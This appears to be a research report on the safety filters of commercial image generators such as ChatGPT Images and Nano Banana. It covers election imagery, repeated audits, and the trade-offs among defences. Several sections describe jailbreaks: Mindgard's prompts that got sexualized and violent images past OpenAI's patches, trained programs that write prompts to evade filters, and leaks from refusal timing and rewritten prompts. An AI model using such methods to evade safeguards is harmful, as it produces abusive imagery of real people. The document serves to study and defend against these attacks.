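The main argument for permitting such pictures is that mocking politicians is a normal part of democratic politics, and a filter that blocks every picture of a politician also blocks the mockery. Fortune (2024) reported that many of the AI images circulating during the 2024 campaign were too absurd to fool anyone. One video showed Trump riding a cat while holding a rifle. After the election, PolitiFact found that AI had not driven two of the main false stories of the campaign's final weeks.

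Politicians use these tools themselves. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York released an advertisement showing an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI parodies of his opponents a year after signing a law against deceptive election deepfakes. A company that banned all such pictures would be deciding which forms of campaigning its customers may use. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, argued in 2025 that AI company employees should not make such decisions.

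News organizations and teachers also have legitimate uses for these images. ChatGPT's cartoons would be enough to illustrate an article about ballot fraud, but a training course for poll workers might need a realistic picture of tampering.

The argument is weak because a joke can lose its context. The Center for Countering Digital Hate traced an AI picture of Trump at a cookout to an account that identifies itself as a parody only in its profile. Other accounts reposted the picture without a fact-check, and one of those posts got 369,500 views. No filter could have predicted the reposts from the original request. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center, objects more broadly that harmless uses like Cuomo's make people accept a practice that will do real damage when malicious people use it.

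A rule about realism avoids part of this problem, because a caricature is still a caricature when someone reposts it. It is probably also easier to enforce than a rule about intent, since an image filter can detect whether a picture looks like a photograph. The rule would still block some legitimate uses. Cartoons can also spread false claims, but they can't serve as evidence that an event took place. Ahmed goes further, arguing that companies should treat election content as a sensitive category and that refusing outright may sometimes be the best response.

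Companies have also responded to election fakes with measures outside the generator. Meta operates an election center and labels AI-generated material it detects on its social networks. OpenAI set up an election "war room" in October 2026 to watch for misuse of its products, according to *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026). Such monitoring may catch an organized campaign even when each picture looks acceptable on its own.

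### What repeated outside audits add

Outside audits apply a standard the company did not write, which is most useful where the company's policy is the main weakness. Outside auditors can also send the same prompts to competing services. Their audits are almost the only public evidence on the Nano Banana models.

Repeated audits can show when a service gets worse, something companies have little reason to announce, and whether companies keep their promises. Before the 2024 elections, the major AI companies jointly pledged to limit deceptive election content. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the agreement's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent progress reports.

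Audits may also lead to fixes. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its first results, and within about two months OpenAI had closed the gap between its fast and slow modes. But OpenAI also released Images 2.5 in that period and had its own reasons to be careful before an election, so the timing doesn't prove that the audit caused the change.

Small samples limit all of these studies. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT Plus failed on 11 of 20 voting scenes, which is consistent with a true failure rate from about 34% to 74%. The difference between that result and Image Creator's 15 of 20 could easily be due to chance. Repeating the same prompts helps, but the only change was one newly accepted prompt for an executive order, far fewer than the six changes in the same direction needed for statistical significance under McNemar's test.

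Auditors also have to choose between keeping their prompts and updating them. Prompts about Biden and Trump are a weak test of how a service treats the candidates of 2026, some of whom it may not recognize. New prompts solve that problem, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones. If auditors have published their old prompts, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, a company can block those particular requests without improving its filters in general.

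A third difficulty is that Ahmed and Norden identify services by product and mode, such as ChatGPT's faster version, rather than by underlying model. A spring test of ChatGPT could have used either Images 2.0 or its predecessor, and by October the product had probably moved to Images 2.5. The improvement could therefore come from a new model, a new filter or a new rule about election scenes.

Auditors also have their own interests. NewsGuard sells services to AI companies for keeping false claims out of their products, and the two nonprofit groups campaign for stricter safeguards. These interests may influence which claims the auditors test and how they describe the results, though they don't make the results wrong.

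## Can a filter's strength change while the version stays the same?

Yes. In June 2026, less than two months after releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI said it had added safeguards to ChatGPT's image generation because of a weakness outside researchers had found. OpenAI did not release its next image version until September.

A version name such as Images 2.0 identifies the image model, but most of the filters are separate programs, which the company can retrain or reconfigure without changing the name or telling anyone. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI writes that it has "continuously improved" its safety stack since the GPT-4o launch, and that its test results apply to the "model and safeguard configurations evaluated".

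API customers can specify the model more exactly, because OpenAI offers dated names such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 as well as general ones such as gpt-image-2. The dated names are presumably meant to keep a customer's software on the same model, but they don't identify the filters. The name chatgpt-image-latest has no date or version number, so even the model behind it can presumably change.

This also makes OpenAI's own comparison of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 harder to interpret. The card doesn't specify whether the company tested the older model with its original filters from April or with the filters in use by September. If it used the September filters, the test would show little of how the filters had improved since April.

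### The Mindgard case

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported two problems with ChatGPT's images to OpenAI in 2026. The first let users obtain sexualized images of real and invented people. Mindgard found it on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published it on 19 February, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed its request slightly and still got concerning images, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

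The second problem involved violent and sexual images:

- **May:** Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they say they could easily get around the block.
- **By 18 June:** The BBC asked OpenAI about the findings and published its report. OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated and had added safeguards against this type of request. Mindgard said that further small changes to the request still produced concerning images.
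- **22 June:** Mindgard published its own account. OpenAI had apparently still not answered the May report, according to Malwarebytes.

OpenAI told the BBC that ChatGPT has several layers of protection and that it combines automated systems with human review. The BBC understood that the company was still monitoring the problem and adding measures to make the model less likely to generate images in response to the request, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carried the BBC's text.

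Those measures seem to target the request more than the resulting picture. An image filter should have recognized pictures this graphic however the user worded the request, so that filter had failed too. A patch that only teaches the model to decline one type of request doesn't fix the image filter, which could explain why altered requests kept working. OpenAI may also have improved the image filter without announcing it.

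The case is good evidence that the filters changed, because OpenAI confirmed it, but much weaker evidence of how much, because neither the BBC nor Malwarebytes gives a success rate. Even if the June safeguards had cut the success rate from 50% to 2%, Mindgard could still have produced new examples by trying often enough. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when a fix looks inadequate. But the BBC saw some of the images, including a new one that the researchers made by approaching the January problem differently.

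That new image suggests that the January weakness remained after both a patch and a change of model. The newest image model was GPT-Image-1.5 in January and Images 2.0 by June. OpenAI says the two versions' safety stacks have the same foundations, so a weakness could easily have carried over. This is partly guesswork, because the BBC identified the chat model (GPT-5.4) but not the image model.

### Changes after a report, and changes without one

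Researchers often warn a company before they publish. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that they coordinate with affected companies first, which gives OpenAI and Google a chance to fix weaknesses before other people learn of them. Some of the published success rates may therefore be for filters that the companies have already changed.

A tester needs to try new prompts made with the same method, as well as the original ones, to tell whether a fix is general. If a method succeeds on 10% of prompts and the company blocks only the prompts in the researchers' report, the original prompts will all fail, but new ones will still succeed 10% of the time.

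Some filters seem to change without announcement. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *DALL-E API*, a user complained that the service had started rejecting innocent requests to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The post mentions gpt-image-1, so it must date from April 2025 or later, at least 18 months after DALL·E 3's release. If the user was right, OpenAI had tightened the filters on its old models, which would help explain why some older success rates for attacks on DALL·E 3 no longer hold.

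Users of Google's models have made similar complaints. *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, a thread on Google's developer forum, opens with a user's report that a harmless request now failed. The user didn't know when the change had happened. The API returned only a general error code, so the cause might have been a technical fault.

Forum posts are also a biased sample. People complain when a service starts blocking their work, but they have little reason to post when it becomes more lenient. Someone reading the forums would therefore think filters were getting stricter even if companies loosened them as often as they tightened them.

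### Moderation settings

Customers of OpenAI's API can change how strict the filters are. The GPT-Image models have two moderation settings, "auto", which is the default, and "low", which OpenAI describes as less restrictive. Kharlapenko and colleagues call "low" much more permissive. They used "auto" for their main test of GPT-Image-2, so the low success rate they found for nudity may not hold for a product whose developer has chosen "low".

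The same researchers measured the effect of changing only a filter's threshold. They ran FLUX.2, a downloadable image model, with OpenAI's moderation tool as the filter. The lenient setup blocked an image only if its score for sexual content reached about 0.85 out of 1, while the strict setup blocked images scoring about 0.05 or higher.

The researchers trained programs to write manipulated prompts against the lenient filter, then tested them against both filters. The table shows the share of images that the automated judge counted as violative.

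| Program | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| First method, original training signal | 2.9% | 0% |
| First method, calibrated judge as training signal | 8.3% | 0% |
| Second method, calibrated judge as training signal | 13.0% | 0% |

Training the programs directly against the strict filter didn't help, because they almost never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. White Circle's own method, the strongest one, succeeded on about 2.9% of prompts, with three tries for each, in smaller runs that apparently used the same strict filter. The stricter threshold completely stopped only the weaker methods, so testing with those alone would make the filter look perfect.

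### The app and the API

The same text can also be treated differently depending on how it reaches the image model. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes two routes through the API. Software can send a prompt directly to the image model or to a chat model that uses the image model as a tool. On the second route, the chat model may refuse the request, and earlier messages in the conversation can affect the result. ChatGPT also puts a chat model between the user and the image model.

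In *API Issue*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users report that the API refused several requests that ChatGPT accepted in the same words. In one case, the API refused even though the developer had chosen the "low" setting, and the error message showed that the image layer had blocked the request as sexual content.

The API may have stricter filters, or ChatGPT's chat model may have added details that led to a milder picture. The number of images could matter too, because the developer had asked the API for six at once. Suppose each image has a 20% chance of triggering the filter, and one flagged image cancels the whole request. The chance that a request for six images fails is then

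1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

The developer says the API sometimes returns fewer images than requested, so one flagged image may not always cancel the rest. The thread also contains only a handful of cases, and one participant who uses only the API had never encountered the problem.

Even so, results from an app and an API are not interchangeable. White Circle tested the services through their APIs, while the Brennan Center described its results by consumer product and mode, so the two groups could get different results from the same image model even with identical prompts and judges.

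### Chance

Chance variation between tries can look like a change in the filters. In July 2026, Mindgard showed Axios a video of a manipulated prompt working on Grok the previous weekend. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused it, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The company behind Grok, which did not respond to Axios, could also have patched the system after the weekend.

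A few refusals aren't enough to show that a filter has changed. If a prompt succeeds on 5% of independent tries, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 consecutive failures. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more would take 299. The same applies to a company that wants to confirm its own fix.

Detecting a partial improvement takes even more attempts. Malwarebytes describes two rounds of tests in which Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) and, five days later, for 29 of 43 (67%). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If only 5% of attempts get past a service's filter, a tester would need roughly 900 independent attempts on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%.

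### What a test should record

To make a result repeatable, testers need to record at least the following:

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date of every attempt | 10 June 2026 | The company may change the filters at any time |
| Model identifier | gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 | General names can later refer to a different model |
| Access route | API, directly to the image model | A chat model may refuse or change the request |
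| Moderation setting | "auto" | "Low" is much more permissive |
| Number of tries | Three per prompt, one image each | More tries make at least one success more likely |

If the request passes through a chat model, testers should record that model's name too, because API customers choose the chat model and the image model separately. Testers should also start each attempt in a new conversation, unless they are studying longer ones, so that earlier messages don't affect the result. Recording which layer blocked a request, when the API reports it, can later help show which filter changed.

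One date for the whole test is not enough, because the filter can change during the test. If a patch halfway through reduced the attack success rate from 10% to 2%, the overall result would be 6%, which was never the true rate. Sending the same small set of prompts at the start and end of the test could reveal a change this large, but not a small one. This check would be especially useful in an adaptive test, where the success rate can also rise because the attack software is learning.

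When comparing two versions, testers should alternate between them on the same days. Otherwise, a change to filters that both versions share could look like a difference between the models.

Nobody can repeat a test after the company withdraws the model, even with a complete record. OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E 3, and it shut down gpt-image-1 in the API on 23 October 2026, about a year and a half after introducing it there.

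## What makes the filters more robust, and what does it cost?

In published tests, stricter cutoffs and filters built on large language models stop the most forbidden pictures, but both usually block more harmless requests too. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments on downloadable models or stand-alone moderation tools. These experiments compare defenses under the same conditions, but they don't measure how much any of them adds to the protection in ChatGPT or Gemini.

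| Defense | How it works | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps forbidden pictures out of what the model learns from | Worse pictures of related harmless subjects |
| Removing concepts | Changes a model so that it no longer draws certain things | Damage to other pictures |
| Prompt classifiers | Reject a request before the model draws it | Refusals of harmless requests that sound bad |
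| Image classifiers | Block the finished picture | Wasted computing, and some blocked harmless pictures |
| Reasoning models | Apply a written policy to the request, the picture and the apparent intent | Slower and more expensive checks |
| Safe completion | Trains the generator to answer with a harmless picture | Pictures that differ from the request without explanation |

### Changing what the model draws

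OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce the harmful material in the training data for Images 2.5, but the model's card doesn't report how large the effect is. A clean test would require training the same model twice, with and without the filtering, which would be very expensive for a large model.

A model that resists prompts for one kind of harmful image may not resist prompts for others. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, PixArt-alpha, a downloadable generator, produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But it produced bloody pictures for 91.2% of the prompts that asked for them. The researchers suspect that PixArt's developers built in a restriction on pornography, though the developers' choice of training pictures could have had the same effect.

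Engineers can also remove concepts from a finished model. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NP, SLD and Safree steer each picture away from forbidden concepts while the model generates it. UCE, RECE and SPEED edit the model's weights directly, and SafetyDPO, MACE and TRCE train the model further.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one risky picture in two tries. The last column gives the FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures. Here it apparently measures how much the model's ordinary pictures differ from the original model's, so lower is better.

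| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal activity | Copyright | Political | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 91.4 | – |
| NP | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 15.8 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 14.9 |
| Safree | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 17.6 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 23.9 | 16.6 |
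| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | failed | failed | 23.1 |
| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 85.4 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | failed | failed | 15.8 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 28.1 | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 |

(The researchers ran separate experiments for copyright and political content, and the FID shown is for the other four categories. "Failed" means that the method left an unusable model.)

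No method protected well against everything. TRCE nearly eliminated pornography but left illegal activity at 40.1%, worse than several weaker methods. MACE gave the best protection in four of the six columns but did the most damage, lowering the score for how well pictures match their descriptions from 30.97 to 25.08, compared with 30.48 for TRCE.

The researchers conclude that stronger protection generally lowers picture quality. TRCE is an exception, with the lowest (best) FID and the second-best protection against violence and disturbing content. However, some of the people who created the benchmark also developed TRCE, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

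These tests used plain requests, so they don't show how the modified models would respond to manipulated ones. Average picture quality can also miss a loss that matters to some users. A model that can no longer draw nudity might still draw good landscapes but fail at medical illustration.

Safe completion trains the model to use its abilities differently, without removing them. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which has this training, generated policy-violating images less than a third as often as instant mode. OpenAI didn't test thinking mode without that training, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning itself. A drawback of safe completion is that the model may misread a harmless request and draw something milder. A count of refusals would miss this error because the user still gets a picture.

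### Checking requests and pictures

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also compares five filters on an otherwise unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Again, the table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a risky picture.

| Filter | Average of 14 subcategories | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 |
| Keyword list | 11.9 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
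| Text classifier | 17.0 | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Q16, a broader image classifier | 51.0 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| All four together | 8.9 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Each of the two image classifiers catches most of the pornography and blood that the other misses, but neither catches many logos. Adding three filters to the keyword list lowered the average only from 11.9% to 8.9%. The researchers built that list for these prompts, and the text classifier held up much better than the list once they disguised the vocabulary. The text classifier was weaker against prompts that conveyed the content indirectly. The combined filter resisted manipulation best, although some manipulated prompts still succeeded.

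The comparison doesn't include harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have gotten a perfect score of zero. Jin and colleagues tested moderation tools on both harmful and harmless requests. The table shows nine of their twelve prompt filters. The overall recall they report seems to combine plain and manipulated prompts, so the figures for plain prompts are calculated from it.

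| Prompt filter | Plain forbidden prompts caught (calculated) | Manipulated prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 17% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Small text classifier | 77% | 95.9% | 14.6% |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | 17% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 30% | 70.1% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation | 74% | 80.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 93.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 69% | 90.6% | 6.7% |
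| GPT-4o | 89% | 93.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 84% | 91.4% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o caught the most forbidden prompts but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, too many for a commercial service. Adding a few examples to its instructions roughly halved the false alarms and lowered recall on plain prompts by only about five percentage points. Clearer instructions can therefore improve a language-model filter with a smaller trade-off than a stricter or more lenient cutoff.

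Every tool except the word list caught a larger share of manipulated prompts than of plain ones. This doesn't mean that disguising a request makes it easier to catch, because the manipulated prompts all came from one published source, and other kinds of manipulation could be much harder to recognize. The plain prompts also included subjects that some of the tools barely cover. OpenAI's tool caught only 5.1% of the prompts about copyright and 15.6% of those about disinformation, while GPT-4o caught 88.2% and 93.7%.

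OpenAI's tool was the best of the twelve at ranking forbidden prompts above harmless ones, with a score of 0.93. Its low recall therefore comes largely from a high cutoff, and a customer who applied a lower cutoff to the tool's scores for each prompt could catch many more forbidden prompts.

The same researchers tested seven image filters on about 11,400 generated pictures. GPT-4o did best, catching 86.4% of the harmful pictures and flagging 2.9% of the harmless ones. A conventional classifier caught 53.5% and flagged 4.2%, while OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 4.0% and flagged 0.3%. GPT-4o raised far fewer false alarms with pictures than with prompts. This may be partly because the researchers used harmfulness scores to choose the prompts for the harmless pictures, which probably left out difficult cases.

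Better checks can also take longer. In these tests, the word list took 1 millisecond per prompt, small text classifiers took about 17 to 31 milliseconds, and Llama Guard 3, a language model built for moderation, took 1.4 seconds. LlavaGuard, a similar model for pictures, took 12.6 seconds per image. These times depend on the hardware. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.6 can make a picture in as little as six seconds, so adding a 12.6-second check would roughly triple that wait.

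There is less evidence on reasoning models that judge intent. OpenAI's reasoning model caught most of the policy-violating images in the company's tests, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of results with and without judging intent. For its biological-risk policy, OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 monitor on 772 images "that fell into this risk category". If all of them were risky, the test could measure what share of risky images the monitor caught, but not how often it flagged harmless ones.

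### Tightening the cutoff

The threshold experiment by Kharlapenko and colleagues is the clearest evidence that changing only a filter's cutoff can affect how well it resists manipulation. Lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.05 reduced the trained programs' success rates to zero.

One program's test, which found no successes, apparently covered 375 images made from 75 starting prompts. Even if the images were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%.

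A few violating pictures still got through at the strict cutoff when the researchers started from prompts that people had written, instead of having the program begin from scratch. They credit the human-written prompts more than anything the program had learned. Their own, stronger method also had some successes. In one set of local runs, further training the model that wrote the prompts raised the success rate from 3.9% to 6.8%.

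### What harmless users lose

The success rates in the threshold experiment show only the benefit of a lower cutoff. A lower cutoff also blocks more harmless requests, because their scores overlap with those of forbidden ones.

The most useful published measurement of this tradeoff for a hosted image service is still OpenAI's 2025 test of GPT-4o image generation with and without refusals by the chat model. Letting the chat model refuse requests cut policy-violating outcomes by about a third but raised the share of permitted requests wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. Adding these refusals has a similar effect to lowering a filter's cutoff, though the two are not quite the same.

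Those conversations came from people testing the limits of the safeguards, and the rate on real-world scenarios was only 0.7%. Most people may therefore rarely notice over-refusal, while those who work near the limits, such as nurses, crime novelists and lingerie sellers, may encounter it often. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report over-refusal, so it's unclear from them whether the newer services wrongly refuse these users less often.

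Because most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrongful blocks than correct ones. For example, a hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them for forbidden pictures.

| Invented figures | Lenient cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests stopped | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Forbidden requests missed | 200 | 50 |
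| Harmless requests blocked | 999 of 999,000 (0.1%) | 9,990 of 999,000 (1%) |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 44% | 9% |

The strict cutoff stops 150 more forbidden pictures but also blocks 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 60 for each additional forbidden picture. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services. If nearly all of those are harmless, raising the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points would affect about 4 million harmless images a week.

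Whether 60 wrongful blocks are a fair price depends on what the forbidden picture would do. Suppose a request has a probability p of being forbidden, a missed violation does harm h, and a wrongful block has cost c. Blocking the request is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (c + h)

If letting a forbidden image through is 60 times as bad as wrongly blocking an allowed one, the service should block anything with more than a 1/61 (1.6%) chance of being forbidden. If the two errors are equally bad, it should block only when that chance is above 50%. So a company could reasonably use a very low cutoff for sexual images of real people and a much higher one for cartoon violence.

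The same formula helps to interpret the two cutoffs in the threshold experiment. If the filter's scores were true probabilities, a cutoff of 0.05 would make sense when a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. A cutoff of 0.85 would make sense only when a wrongful block is almost six times as bad as a miss. But filter scores often aren't true probabilities, so a company would have to check them against labeled examples before using the formula.

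A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, which changing the cutoff cannot do. But a company still has to choose a cutoff for it, and that choice determines whether the filter stops more violations, blocks fewer harmless requests, or does some of each.

### Giving attackers less to work with

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures based on their study of the DALL·E filters. They describe them as fairly cheap patches that don't need extensive research:

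- Delayed refusals: the service waits before refusing, so that a refusal takes as long as a typical picture and its timing no longer shows which filter was responsible.
- Hidden rewrites: the service stops showing users the rewritten prompt and removes it from the chat model's memory once the picture is made, so that the model can't reveal it later.
- Wider language coverage: the service translates requests into a language its filters handle well, or has the language model work through the translation step by step before the safety check.
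- Remembered refusals: the service stores each refused request for a limited time and immediately refuses exact repeats.
- Less revealing interfaces: the app and the API send users only the information they need, without internal details of the system.
- Shared filters: the company uses the same filters for all its image models, including older ones.

The researchers checked the feasibility of only the first. They found that standard statistical curves fit the response times of successful requests closely enough that a test detected no difference (p-values of 0.89 for DALL·E 2, 0.19 for DALL·E 3 in the API and 0.11 in ChatGPT), so a service could draw its delays from such curves. However, the standard version of this test is too lenient if the curve was fitted to the same data, as it seems to have been here. A service could avoid this problem by drawing delays from its own records of recent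 successful requests. The check also doesn't show how much the delays would reduce successful manipulation. Everyone whose request is refused would wait longer to find out.

Wider language coverage is probably the most valuable of the six, because it closes a gap that let DALL·E 3 produce harmful pictures. But translation programs tend to be least reliable in the languages with the least training text, which are also the languages the filters handle worst. A mistranslation could make a harmless request look forbidden. For the long term, the researchers favor training models on more representative data.

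Remembering refusals would help against simple repetition. If a prompt has a 5% chance of success on each independent try and every failure is a refusal, 20 tries succeed at least once about 64% of the time. With the memory in place, the first refusal would end the series. But a user whose harmless request was refused by chance could no longer try again right away. The time limit reduces this problem, because the user can retry the request once the limit expires.

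Shared filters would stop people from turning to an older model with weaker protection. But a single weakness would then affect every model, and software built on an older model could suddenly stop working when the company adds a stricter filter.

Villa and colleagues suggest future research on systems that look for suspicious patterns across requests, such as a long series of near-identical prompts that are alternately refused and accepted. Such systems could catch an attack in which no single request looks alarming. But the service would have to keep and compare people's requests, which creates a privacy risk, and a well-funded attacker may be able to hide the pattern.

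Three of the six countermeasures work by revealing less, and these are the hardest to apply without hindering ordinary users, because any detail that helps an attacker adjust a request also helps an honest user correct one. The researchers presume that OpenAI showed the rewritten prompts so that users could see why a picture came out as it did, and they suggest restoring a prompt temporarily when someone asks for a variation of the picture. People on the companies' forums already complain about general error codes that don't show whether they broke a rule or the service had a fault.

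Hiding information would also make outside testing harder. Villa and colleagues could measure how DALL·E 3 softened requests only because the API returned the rewritten text. Testers who don't know which layer blocked a request also can't tell which filter has changed. In the same paper, the researchers criticize OpenAI's filters for lacking transparency and call for shared filters that outsiders have tested rigorously. The two positions are compatible because a company can publish how its filters work and how often they fail without explaining each refusal in detail.

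A reasonable compromise would be to name the policy area behind a refusal and offer a way to appeal, but withhold the score, the layer and the words that triggered it. This would still help attackers somewhat, but that is probably acceptable for most content, because honest users far outnumber attackers and many of them need the explanation. The case for refusing without explanation is much stronger for child sexual abuse material or biological weapons, where a single success could do grave harm.
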